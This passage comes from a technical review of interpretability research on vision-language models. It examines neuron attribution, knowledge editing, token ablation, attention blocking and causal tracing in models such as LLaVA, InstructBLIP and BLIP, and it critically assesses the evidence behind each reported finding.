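| Direct contribution | 0.559 | 0.362 |
| NAM | 0.611 | 0.350 |

NAM ranks first in both columns, but its lead over plain activation in the first column is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.05. Fang and colleagues say that NAM needs nearly 15 per cent less change than the best alternative, but in the three edits they list, the reduction is between 1.5 and 3.3 per cent.

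The second column also favours active neurons, whatever their meaning. The network multiplies a change in output weights by the neuron's activation, so a neuron that is twice as active needs half the change to have the same effect.

The method in the first row measures how the output changes when a neuron changes. It found the neurons with the least fitting words, even though it seems the most direct way to find neurons that matter. For a picture of a girl on a horse, its top neuron decoded to "vehicles", "trucks" and "cars". Single neurons may have too little effect to measure reliably. Or many important neurons may not resemble words, in which case the similarity column measures the wrong property.

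NAM's writing and drawing neurons only partly overlapped. In the examples, the top neuron for writing "horse" was also the top neuron for drawing a horse, but the top writing and drawing neurons differed for dogs and for ships.

### Concepts that need several tokens or neurons

All these methods score neurons against single tokens, which is awkward for a concept such as "fire hydrant". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided tokens altogether. They had Stable Diffusion draw pictures of a concept and used its attention to find the patches that showed it. Then they replaced those patches with noise inside the vision encoder and had the multimodal model caption both versions. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the two captions:

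Δ = mean activation with the object − mean activation without it

Each neuron has a degree of membership in a concept, from 0 to 1. The degree is high if the neuron often ranks among the top 100 for that concept, with large differences. A neuron can belong to several concepts at once. The team kept the top fifth of the candidates for each of 80 kinds of object, an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT.

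The method improved only slightly on its predecessors. In LLaVA-NeXT, the BERTScore between the concept and the decoded words was 0.560, against 0.549 for the direct score and 0.533 for the gradient score. For concepts of several tokens, it was 0.411, with no baseline for comparison. The result is still a useful check on the direct score. Wang and colleagues select neurons without consulting the vocabulary, yet the output weights of those neurons resemble the right words, which makes it more likely that some neurons link image content to words.

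Masking the dog also changed the caption from "a dog swimming in the water" to "water with ripples". So the neuron's activation may have changed because the dog was hidden or because the model was generating different words. Feeding the model the same caption in both conditions could separate these explanations.

The team also tried to improve the model's answers by amplifying the selected neurons along with neurons they had found for question words such as "where" and "how many". Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Switching off both groups, which together make up less than 1 per cent of all neurons, lowered LLaVA-NeXT's performance on one set of questions by around 10 per cent, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

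### Asking for one fact in three ways

If the same neurons supply a fact whether the model reads a name or sees a picture, changing them should change the answer in both cases. Fu and colleagues tested this with three versions of each question:

- *Text only:* "What is the country of origin of the Angora rabbit?"
- *Image:* a photograph with a question about "the rabbit in the photo"
- *Both:* the photograph with a question that names the Angora rabbit

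For each version, they ranked the language model's neurons by Pan and colleagues' direct score. In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for text and the top 1,000 for images had an overlap of only 0.022, while the sets for images alone and for text and images together had an overlap of about 0.93. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between the text and image sets was around 0.3.

The team concludes from this that multimodal models keep knowledge in separate pathways for each modality. But the image version still contains a written question, and it differs from the text-only version partly in having an image at all. Neurons that respond to the presence of any image, whatever it shows, would produce the same pattern. InstructBLIP's top neuron for the rabbit photograph decoded to "hole", "golf" and "course", which suggests that it has little to do with rabbits or countries. Adding an unrelated photograph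 to the text-only question would show how much of the difference comes from the presence of an image alone.

The team then edited the neurons to produce a new answer. Their method, DECODE, adds a learned vector to the output column of each selected neuron (20 neurons in InstructBLIP and 40 in LLaVA-1.5). Training raises the probability of the new answer and penalises other changes in the model's predictions. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered with the new fact.

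| Neurons edited | InstructBLIP: text only | InstructBLIP: with picture | LLaVA-1.5: text only | LLaVA-1.5: with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text set | 88.7 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| Image set | 86.7 | 84.0 | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| Text set, then image set | 86.8 | 84.0 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| Image set, then text set | 96.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 93.8 |

Editing both sets worked best, but for InstructBLIP the image set had to be edited first. Editing the text set before the image set gave almost the same result as editing the image set alone. Fu and colleagues attribute this effect of order to the Q-Former, which makes InstructBLIP access knowledge mainly through visual information. That does not obviously explain why the text edit added almost nothing when it came first.

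LLaVA provides the best evidence for separate pathways, because its text edit seldom carried over to questions with pictures. Failed recognition could explain part of this, because a model that can't identify the rabbit in a photograph can't look up any fact about it, including the edited one.

In InstructBLIP, however, editing only the image set fixed 86.7 per cent of the text-only questions, almost as many as editing the text set, even though the two sets hardly overlap. A neuron can fall outside the top 1,000 for text and still be active enough to produce the new answer. A small overlap between lists of top neurons is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is stored separately.

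How well an edit carries over also depends on the method. FiNE, which *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduced for text-only models, also edits selected neurons. In LLaVA, it produced the new fact for 97.0 per cent of questions with pictures and 92.7 per cent of text-only ones, a gap of about 4 points. In InstructBLIP, the gap was 18 points. Ordinary fine-tuning scored above 98 per cent on both kinds of question in all three models, but it changed unrelated answers much more.

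DECODE's edits also changed answers to unrelated questions. In InstructBLIP, the similarity between those answers before and after the edit was only about 46 per cent.

Attribution to a single token can mislead, as one failed edit shows. The team tried to change the fact that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a New World warbler. The top text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it was related to the first letters of "warbler" rather than to birds. Editing it changed how the model handled those letters but left the fact largely intact.

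### Visual neurons or shared ones?

The horse neuron in GPT-J is active on pictures of horses, but GPT-J was trained only on text and then frozen. The neuron's output weights therefore pointed towards "horses" and "ponies" before the model received its first image. The neuron presumably did something similar for text about horses, and the projector learned to produce vectors that activate it.

This makes it a shared neuron that images can also activate, which fits the original finding that a single linear map is enough to connect the two networks. The case is less clear for LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA's language model was also trained on images, so some of its neurons could have become more visual. InstructBLIP's language model stayed frozen, and in that model the image edit carried over to text almost completely.

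An attribution score computed on a picture of a horse doesn't show whether a neuron is specific to images, because it doesn't measure the neuron's role in a sentence without a picture. The simplest test would be to compute the score for the same word twice, once after a photograph of a horse and once after a written description of one, and then switch off the neurons that rank highly only for the photograph. If the model could still complete the description but could no longer name the animal in the picture, that would be evidence that those neurons are visual.

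## Intervening on image tokens and layers

Researchers can intervene on the image information instead of switching off neurons. They can erase image tokens, block text positions from attending to them, or move hidden states from one place in the computation to another. If the answer changes, it depended on that information at that place and in those layers.

### Three operations

Take a photograph of a dog on a sofa and the question "What is on the sofa?"

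Token ablation erases part of the picture after the projector has done its work. The experimenter chooses a set S of positions, such as the patches that show the dog, and replaces their image tokens with an average token ē:

eᵢ′ = ē if i is in S, otherwise eᵢ

If replacing some image tokens changes the model's answer to "a cushion", its original answer depended on information in those tokens. An average image token is a better replacement than a vector of zeros because its length is closer to that of the vectors the model usually receives at image positions.

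Attention blocking leaves the tokens intact and cuts connections between positions. In the chosen layers, the experimenter sets the attention scores between two groups of positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Suppose the word "sofa" in the question gives a score of 2 to a dog patch, 1 to a sofa patch and 1 to the word "on":

| | Dog patch | Sofa patch | "on" |
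|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before blocking | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Weights with the dog patch blocked | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Blocking the dog patch also amplifies the remaining positions, because they take over its share of the attention. Information about the dog can also still reach the question through the sofa patch, if the sofa patch picked it up in an earlier layer.

Patching copies a hidden state from one computation into another. The experimenter could run the model on an image of a cat on the same sofa, save the hidden states at the cat's patches after layer 10, and insert them into the run with the dog. If the answer changes to "a cat", those states were enough to determine which animal the model named. The experimenter can also copy states between layers of the same run, for example by inserting states from layer 20 at layer 5.

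All three operations give the model something it never encountered in training, so a wrong answer may come from the disturbance itself. The results depend heavily on what the experimenter compares them with.

### Erasing an object

CLIP's attention mixes information from across the image, so the tokens at a dog's location may not be the ones that carry information about the dog to the language model. CLIP's sink tokens, also called register tokens, could matter more if they do summarise the whole image. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues tested this by ablating tokens.

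They chose simple COCO photographs with a small object that appeared only once. They kept a photograph only if the model recognised the object but failed to when they covered it with noise in the picture. This excludes cases where the model guesses the object from its surroundings. They then replaced groups of image tokens with the average token from 50,000 other photographs. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong.

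| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and tokens up to two positions away (60) | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Highest gradient scores (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
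| Random (250) | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The gradient scores estimate how much each token contributed to a "Yes" answer when the team asked whether the object was present. Even against this strong baseline, the tokens on and around the object mattered more. The register tokens hardly mattered, which agrees with what Fan and colleagues found when they removed LLaVA's sink tokens.

However, information about an object seems to spread into neighbouring tokens, so it is only partly localised. Replacing the object's own tokens removed the object from only a third of the descriptions, and also replacing the ring around them more than doubled the effect. This makes the random tokens a lenient control, because they are scattered across the image and their intact neighbours can compensate for them. Replacing a compact block of 33 tokens over a different object would be a stricter control, and would also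 show whether erasing the ball leaves the dog recognisable.

The LLaVA-1.5 figures are less precise than they look, because they probably rest on about 40 images. Neo and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,318 images, but nearly every percentage in the first two columns is a multiple of 1/39 (28/39 is 71.8 per cent), and those for random tokens are multiples of 1/41. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, shows the same pattern, and its figures have much finer steps, which suggests several hundred images. Replacing the object and its adjacent tokens removed 82.9 per cent of LLaVA-Phi's descriptions, against 8.5 per cent for 40 random tokens.

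*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of ablation on three models, some of them from the newer InternVL family. Ablating the object's tokens again hurt performance more than ablating an equal number of random or gradient-selected tokens. The models' ability to locate the object suffered more than their ability to name it, presumably because the surroundings can help identify an object but don't show exactly where it ends.

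### From the picture to the question to the answer

In LLaVA, the answer begins at the last position of the input. Image content can reach that position directly, or it can first enter the question's tokens and travel on from there. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked these routes one at a time. They used six types of question about photographs, with about 920 examples of each, and kept only questions that the models answered correctly. For each layer they blocked a route in a window of nine layers around it and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

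change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the change is −60 per cent, although the right answer may still be the most likely one. These are the main results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers:

| Route blocked | Where it matters | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | layers 0 to 4 | about 60% on average |
| Image to question | around layer 10 | about 21% in four types of question, less in two |
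| Question to last position | middle layers | up to about 30% for questions about attributes |
| Image to last position | nowhere in particular | almost none |

Information from the image therefore moves first into the question and from there to the answer. Zhang and colleagues also separated the image patches that show the objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the scene to the question, then details of the relevant objects.

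The order of events seems reliable, since three other LLaVA models showed it too. The "general impression" interpretation is more speculative. If an object covers 40 of the 576 patches, the other group has 536, and blocking that many more connections may do more damage regardless of what information they carry. The first drop was also much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Blocking 40 randomly chosen background patches could show how much of the drop comes from the number of connections.

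Deleting all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B left accuracy unchanged and made the model run about 40 per cent faster, which supports the claim that the model stops using the image early. By the middle layers, the logit lens often showed the answer at the last position, with a probability of 20 to 70 per cent, but in lower case. The later layers replaced it with the capitalised form.

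Neo and colleagues found a larger role for the direct route. When they stopped the last position of LLaVA-1.5 from reading the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24, performance fell to 82 per cent of its original level. Blocking this route in every layer lowered it to 67 per cent. Blocking the rest of the image mattered mostly in the first ten layers, where it lowered performance to 88 per cent. The other study found the same order, with the surroundings mattering first and the object later.

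The two studies conflict less than it seems. In both, the model keeps most of its performance when the last position cannot attend directly to the image, so much of the information must pass through other text positions. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route in only nine layers at a time, which left it open in the others. They also used different questions. Three of their six question types offer the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and a fourth needs only yes or no. The position of "wood" can then collect the evidence from the image and pass on little more than whether "wood" is correct. Neo and colleagues asked for the name of an object that appears nowhere in the prompt, so the last position may have to draw on the image directly. In the LLaVA-1.5-13B results, the one question type with a slight direct flow asks where in the image something is, also without offering options.

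Both designs block only a window of layers at a time. This is a weakness, because information that can cross in any of several layers may still get through outside whichever window is blocked. *What's in the Image?* (2024) describes an alternative that blocks a route from a chosen layer through the last one, so information cannot take that route in a later layer.

The route through the question also appears in a model other than LLaVA, and for video and audio. According to *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), blocking video and audio from the question caused large drops in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on every task, while blocking them from the last position changed almost nothing. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives a compatible account, based on measurements and then tested by blocking the route from image to question in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the measured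 information about the answer that only the visual part supplies shrinks from layer to layer, while the information that only the language part supplies rises sharply near the final layer.

Zhang and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA, detailed captions in place of the image. In the lower layers, information then flowed directly from the caption to the last position, which rarely happened with image tokens. The language model therefore processes an image differently from a text description of it.

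### Removing the processing of image tokens

Attention blocking stops text tokens from attending to image tokens. Fan and colleagues instead let text tokens attend to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but limited how the language model could change the image tokens. One version removed attention's contribution to the hidden states at image positions, and another removed the feed-forward networks' contribution. In other versions, the image tokens entered the language model late, at layer 4, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so the question's tokens passed through the earlier layers without them. The researchers retrained each version before testing it.

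| Version | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| No attention updates | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward updates | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Image enters at layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Image enters at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
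| Image enters at layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Image enters at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Image enters at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

Scores on general questions and hallucination tests barely changed in any version. Reading text became slightly worse without either kind of update. The exception was locating the object that a phrase describes, such as "the man on the left", where the score fell by almost 17 points without attention between image tokens. An image token can't represent its patch as showing the man on the left without information about the other man. CLIP's own attention supplies some of this information, but apparently not enough.

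(The paper's appendix prints the attention and feed-forward rows the other way round. Its caption and the main text both agree with the order shown here.)

The location score even rose, from 54.0 to 56.8, when the image tokens entered at layer 5. Fan and colleagues suggest that the first layers add noise to the spatial information. The gain could also come from the additional training, since the table doesn't include an ordinary LLaVA retrained the same way. The score dropped again when the tokens entered at layer 8 or 10, so some of the processing between about layers 6 and 10 seems useful for this task.

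How can a model skip its first layers at so little cost if blocking the image from the question in layers 0 to 4 lowers the probability of the right answer by 60 per cent? The two experiments differ in three ways:

- *Operation.* Zhang and colleagues blocked connections in a finished model, which had learned to use them. Fan and colleagues let the model adapt to their absence, so the later layers could learn to do the work.
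- *Model.* The 60 per cent refers to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The smaller version, which the skipping experiment used, depended less on the early layers.
- *Measure.* A large fall in probability can leave the answer unchanged, and benchmarks record only the answer.

The difference in operation is probably the most important, because blocking shows which layers a particular trained model relies on, while retraining shows which layers any such model needs. A model may rely on certain layers even though others could have learned to do the same job. On this reading, the early layers of LLaVA carry image content into the question because nothing prevented them from doing so during training.

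In one intervention that needed no retraining, the team skipped the second layer's feed-forward update for all image tokens except sinks, and the average stayed at 52.8. This is only one of 32 layers, so the result is little evidence about the others, but it shows that at least some early processing is dispensable in the original model.

### The same task in pictures and in words

Multimodal models tend to do better on a task when it is given as text rather than as an image. For example, they count bananas more accurately in a list of words than in a picture. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked in *Same Task, Different Circuits* whether models use different internal mechanisms for the two versions. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks: counting objects, simple arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of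 a scene. Each task had an image version and a text version with the same content.

For each version they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do most of the task without the others. A component is an attention head or a single neuron at a particular position in the input. The team estimated its importance by comparing two prompts with different answers:

importance ≈ |(a′ − a) × average gradient|

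Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and the gradient measures how strongly the activation affects the model's preference for the right answer over the other. With activations of 2 and 5 and an average gradient of 0.1, the importance is 0.3. This approximates the effect of patching each activation from one prompt into the other, which would take far too long to do for every component.

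They then kept the most important components and patched all others with activations from the other prompt. If the full model prefers the right answer by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4, and a model with every component patched by −1, the circuit's faithfulness is

(4 − (−1)) / (5 − (−1)) = 0.83

The team used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. On average it contained 7 per cent of the components for text and 15 per cent for images.

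The circuits had little in common. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap, the average was 0.18. The team also divided each circuit by position:

| Part of the circuit | Overlap | Effect of swapping it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the image, or the text that replaces it | close to 0 | large loss |
| Query: the question | 0.12 | little loss |
| Generation: the last position | 0.38 | little loss |

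The swaps are the more informative test. For example, when Nikankin and colleagues replaced the part of the text circuit that handles the question with its counterpart from the image circuit, the text circuit still worked. Only the part that processes the data itself could not be exchanged. The successful swaps show that components that barely overlap can do the same job, so a low overlap alone doesn't show that a model processes two modalities differently. The circuits' sizes also limit the overlap. Even if a text circuit of 7 per cent lay entirely inside an image circuit of 15 per cent, the two would share only 7/15 of their combined components.

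Nikankin and colleagues also observed that image states come to resemble the matching text states only in later layers. They argue that this is too late for the question and answer to make full use of them. To test this, they used back-patching, which takes the hidden states of the image tokens from a later layer and inserts them at an earlier one. The question's tokens could then use well-developed image states from the start. Without any training, this closed an average of a third of the gap between scores on the text and image versions of the tasks.

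The result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Back-patched image tokens pass through some layers twice, and this extra processing could help even if resemblance to text were irrelevant.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that models fail at factual recall because they recognise the person or landmark in an image too late to retrieve facts about it. To name a landmark's country, a model must first identify the landmark and then look up its country. It can identify a landmark from a written name in the first layers. If it identifies one from a photograph only in layer 20, after the layers that look up facts, it may recognise the landmark but fail to retrieve its country.

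Back-patching works by giving image tokens more processing, which seems to conflict with the finding that they need little. But the experiments used different tasks and models. Most of the benchmarks in the skipping experiment ask about things that CLIP's features may already express well. Counting, ordering objects and recalling facts demand more, and in the other study, performance on the comparable task of locating objects fell without attention between image tokens. Nobody has yet back-patched LLaVA-1.5 on the skipping benchmarks, or trained Qwen2-VL to take in images at a later layer and tested it on counting.

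### Steering an image with English words

If image states come to resemble words, it should be possible to replace them with words. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space in its middle layers, and that its main language, usually English, structures this space. They applied the logit lens to LLaVA's image states for pictures of a single colour. In the middle layers, the colour's name was the nearest word in the whole vocabulary for up to about 20 per cent of the patches.

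They tested the causal role of this space on another model, Chameleon-7B. They showed it pictures with two colours, say red and blue, and replaced the hidden states of the red patches from a certain layer on with

u(green) − u(red)

where u is the unembedding vector of a word. Then they asked which two colours the picture contained. They counted only "green and blue" as a success. A model that had simply become more inclined to write "green" might have dropped the blue instead, so this rules out the crudest explanation. At the best layer, the intervention succeeded in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases.

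The model can evidently read a word direction at an image position as a colour in the picture, but its own image states may not have that form. The replacement discards everything the patch contained and holds the new vector constant through all later layers, which amounts to writing "green" over half the image. Wu and colleagues discuss this objection and point out that Chameleon never saw such half-images in training. That makes its success more impressive but doesn't show that the word and the original state work in the same way. Plain colours are also an unusually easy case, because each has a common one-word name.

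Their audio experiment avoids part of the problem. They played animal sounds to SALMONN, a model that accepts audio and text, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added a vector to the hidden states that pointed from one animal name to another, such as from a mammal to a bird. The original sound stayed in place, and the model had to answer yes or no instead of repeating the inserted word. As they made the vector longer, the answers moved in the expected direction. A similar image experiment could change a dog into a pigeon and ask how many legs the animal has.

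### Routes rather than neurons

These methods show where information passes but not which neurons encode it. Erasing a token changes the input to every neuron at its position. Skipping one feed-forward update in LLaVA-1.5-7B removes the output of 11,008 neurons at each affected image token.

Intervening on layers can be coarse. Zhang and colleagues removed the output of either attention or the feed-forward networks at the question's positions, in nine layers at a time, and compared the words that the logit lens returned for those positions at the end with the original words. When the nine layers started from the first, removing the feed-forward outputs reduced the overlap by about 90 per cent, against about 60 per cent for attention. Feed-forward networks clearly help to build up the meaning of the question and the image. But nine layers of the 7-billion-parameter model contain about 99,000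 neurons, and removing all their outputs together does not show what each neuron does, such as whether it responds to horses or to punctuation.

Nikankin and colleagues' circuits contain individual neurons, but a neuron's membership in an image circuit means only that it helps with that task at that position. The successful swaps show that a different set of neurons can often replace those in the image circuit, which is a reason not to call neurons visual just because they belong to that circuit.

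### Translation into words and the three stages

Huo and colleagues propose three stages, starting with early layers that align image tokens further with the word-embedding space. The interventions give this first stage little support. Image tokens can enter at layer 5 without loss on most tasks, so those tasks do not need earlier layers to translate the tokens. Fan and colleagues also found that the projector does not take over the translation when the image enters late. At the point of entry, the share of tokens whose nearest words include the object's label is about the same as when the image enters at the first layer, and it then rises more gradually over the following layers.

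The timing also fits the idea poorly. Using the logit lens, Neo and colleagues found that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 matched the object's name most often around layer 26 of 33 (counting the input as one), where only 24 per cent of the object's tokens did. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the best layer was about 25 of 29, where 6.5 per cent of all image tokens matched. But most of the image information needed to answer the question reaches the question's tokens in roughly the first third of the network. The logit lens favours late layers, so the true peak may come earlier. Krojer and colleagues' contextual lens suggests that it does, because it matches image tokens at the input to middle-layer representations of words. But if image tokens already resemble those representations at the input, the first layers would have little left to translate.

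The 60 per cent drop shows that those layers do some processing in an ordinary LLaVA. The interventions suggest that this happens mainly at the positions of the question tokens, which take in image content, while the image tokens change little.

The blocking experiments also describe a sequence of three steps across the whole network: information about the scene moves to the question tokens, then information about the relevant objects does, and finally the result passes to the last position. These steps only partly match the three stages of Huo and colleagues. Both accounts end with layers that prepare the output, and the change from lower-case to capitalised answers is good evidence for that. For the earlier steps, the blocking experiments describe movement between positions, while Huo and colleagues describe a change in the image features themselves. The boundaries between steps are also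 blurred, since the two transfers from image to question gradually merged into one as Zhang and colleagues widened their window from 1 to 15 layers.

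## What can be explained in text-only models but not yet in multimodal ones

Researchers explain text-only models' answers mainly with three tools. Causal tracing shows which layers and positions an answer depends on, feature dictionaries break hidden states down into concepts, and circuit tracing shows how those concepts influence one another. All three now have multimodal versions, but these have produced fewer and less certain results.

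### Causal tracing with words

Causal tracing is a form of patching. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) explains it with the prompt "The capital of Canada is". The experimenter adds random noise to the embedding of "Canada", so that the model no longer answers "Ottawa", and then restores hidden states from the undisturbed run. A state that brings "Ottawa" back contained enough information to retrieve the answer. With p for the probability of the right answer, one can measure this as

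recovery = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If the probability is 0.80 without noise, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after the restoration, the recovery is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5.

The experimenter can replace "Canada" with "France" instead of adding noise. Both prompts are then ordinary sentences that differ in one word, and every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Researchers have used such methods to trace factual answers in text-only models to the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, and have changed the facts these models recall by editing those layers.

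An object in a photograph can't be replaced this cleanly. Swapping a dog for a cat also changes outlines, shadows and the number of patches the animal covers, and the vision encoder spreads these changes to other patches.

### Noise on a whole image

An early attempt, *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), therefore used noise. It studied BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2 with a 12-layer encoder that reads the question and takes in the image through cross-attention, and a 12-layer decoder that writes the answer. The team chose questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, and added noise to all 577 image vectors. Over 200 questions, restoring a state to its noise-free value helped almost only in the last encoder layer and the last three decoder layers.

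Palit and colleagues offer two explanations. BLIP may process the image and question separately until the end, or its last layers may override what the earlier ones computed. The experiment's design supports the second explanation, because cross-attention reintroduces the noisy image at every layer. A state restored early in the encoder is therefore exposed to the noise again in every later layer, whereas one restored in the last layer is not.

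### Pairs of pictures

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) looked for a visual equivalent of swapping names. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of pictures that differ in one known property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, or a happy and an angry face. They ask the model a question that names both options. They then run the model on the goat picture, insert the hidden state that the word "puppy" had in the run on the puppy picture, and measure how far the answer moves towards "puppy".

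For BLIP, the feed-forward networks of the middle layers appeared important when picture pairs were used, while noise again highlighted only the last layer. The noisy or exchanged picture re-enters at every layer in both experiments, so this alone can't explain the difference, and the noise itself must have affected the earlier result. Golovanevsky and colleagues also argue that picture pairs are better because their results resemble those for text, which is a little circular if one wants to know whether multimodal models differ from text models. It is more reassuring that pictures edited with Stable Diffusion, for example to seat a man on a chair instead of sand, gave similar results to pairs of real photographs.

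The team then examined individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. One head in BLIP connected words to the patches that showed them. In LLaVA-1.5, the heads that mattered across tasks and for both modalities only moved attention away from a few uninformative patches. The team concludes that LLaVA's self-attention does not link words to objects in the way BLIP's cross-attention does. However, they looked at LLaVA's attention from the marker that opens the answer. In the blocking experiments, image content mostly reached the answer through the question's tokens, so heads that link words to objects may be active at those tokens instead.

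Even these pairs are less closely matched than two text prompts that differ only in a name, because the backgrounds can differ and the goat doesn't cover the same patches as the puppy. NOTICE can compare the two runs at the word "puppy", because the question is the same in both, but it can't identify which image tokens supplied the evidence.

### Where LLaVA retrieves facts

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, applied causal tracing to factual questions about pictures. Adding noise to LLaVA's 576 image tokens did so much damage that restoring a few layers couldn't repair it. Text-only studies usually add noise to fewer than five tokens.

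The team therefore changed the question instead of the picture. For a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which makes the picture irrelevant. They then restored the outputs of feed-forward networks or attention layers from the original run and checked whether "Seattle" became likely again.

Basu and colleagues found that the feed-forward networks that mattered for retrieving facts were in layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA-7B. When they asked the same questions in words only to Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA, the networks that mattered were in layers 4 to 7. Restoring one layer at a time was enough to see an effect in LLaVA, but in Vicuna they had to restore at least five together. They conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier layers and rely less on stored knowledge.

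But the two models are given different phrases. Vicuna has to combine the tokens of "Space Needle" into a name before it can retrieve any facts, whereas LLaVA is given "this building", which only refers to the picture. Restoring an early layer at "this building" may reinstate the instruction to use the picture, after which later layers recognise the landmark and retrieve its city. The trace would then show where LLaVA resolves what the phrase refers to, not where it stores facts. This would also fit better with the proposal by Venhoff and colleagues that models recognise landmarks in pictures rather late. Swapping the photograph for one of another landmark while keeping the question fixed could help decide between these interpretations.

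Basu and colleagues supported their account by editing an early layer. They chose a new output z* that made the right answer likely, then changed the output matrix W of one feed-forward network to minimise

‖Wk − z*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where k is the matrix's input at the end of the phrase and W₀ the original matrix. The second term keeps the change small. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when the team rephrased the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 per cent. Edits to middle or late layers worked less well. Early layers are evidently a good place to change an answer, but the facts need not have been there before. The team chose z* for its effect on the answer, and later layers can pass that effect on whatever the edited layer did originally.

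They also measured which image tokens contribute most to the phrase through the first attention layer, and found that these were about the last 36 of the 576. With 24 patches to a row, these tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the picture, which often won't contain the object in question. The team suggests that they summarise the image. Another possible reason is that they are closest to the question in the sequence. Neo and colleagues found that the tokens on and around an object matter most, so it would be useful to test the effect of erasing these 36.

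### Restoring a spoiled photograph

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, solved the problem of matching positions by corrupting the photograph instead of swapping it for another. They blurred photographs, darkened them or added pixel noise, and selected questions that a model answered correctly with the original and wrongly with the corrupted version. They then replaced image tokens in the corrupted run with those from the original. Because every patch has an exact counterpart, they could trace the image positions themselves, which they did in seven models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

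The team ranked tokens by multiplying the change in each token's state by the gradient, much as Nikankin and colleagues estimated the importance of components. In four models, restoring the 12 to 23 highest-scoring tokens in the vision encoder repaired half as many answers as restoring all the tokens. When the team restored tokens in random order, it needed four to fifteen times as many to repair the same number of answers.

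Inside the language model, restoring the whole image stops helping after a certain layer, because the text positions have already taken in the corrupted content. This layer differs between models. In a separate test on clean pictures, the team replaced the image tokens from some layer on with those of a plain grey image. The test predicted the layer where restoration stops helping to within about 1.5 layers on average, compared with an error of about 3.7 layers when assuming the same relative depth for every model.

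But blur affects every visible detail. Swapping "Canada" for "France" in text changes only one fact, whereas restoring a blurred patch may bring back a colour, an edge and a shape together. The method can show which image tokens an answer depends on and for how long, but not which concept they contribute.

### Why researchers look beyond single neurons

Causal tracing locates information without naming it, and single neurons are often poor names. The horse neuron in GPT-J was a favourable case. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. This can work as long as few of the concepts occur at the same time. Here three concepts share two neurons:

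| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tumour | −0.5 | −0.87 |

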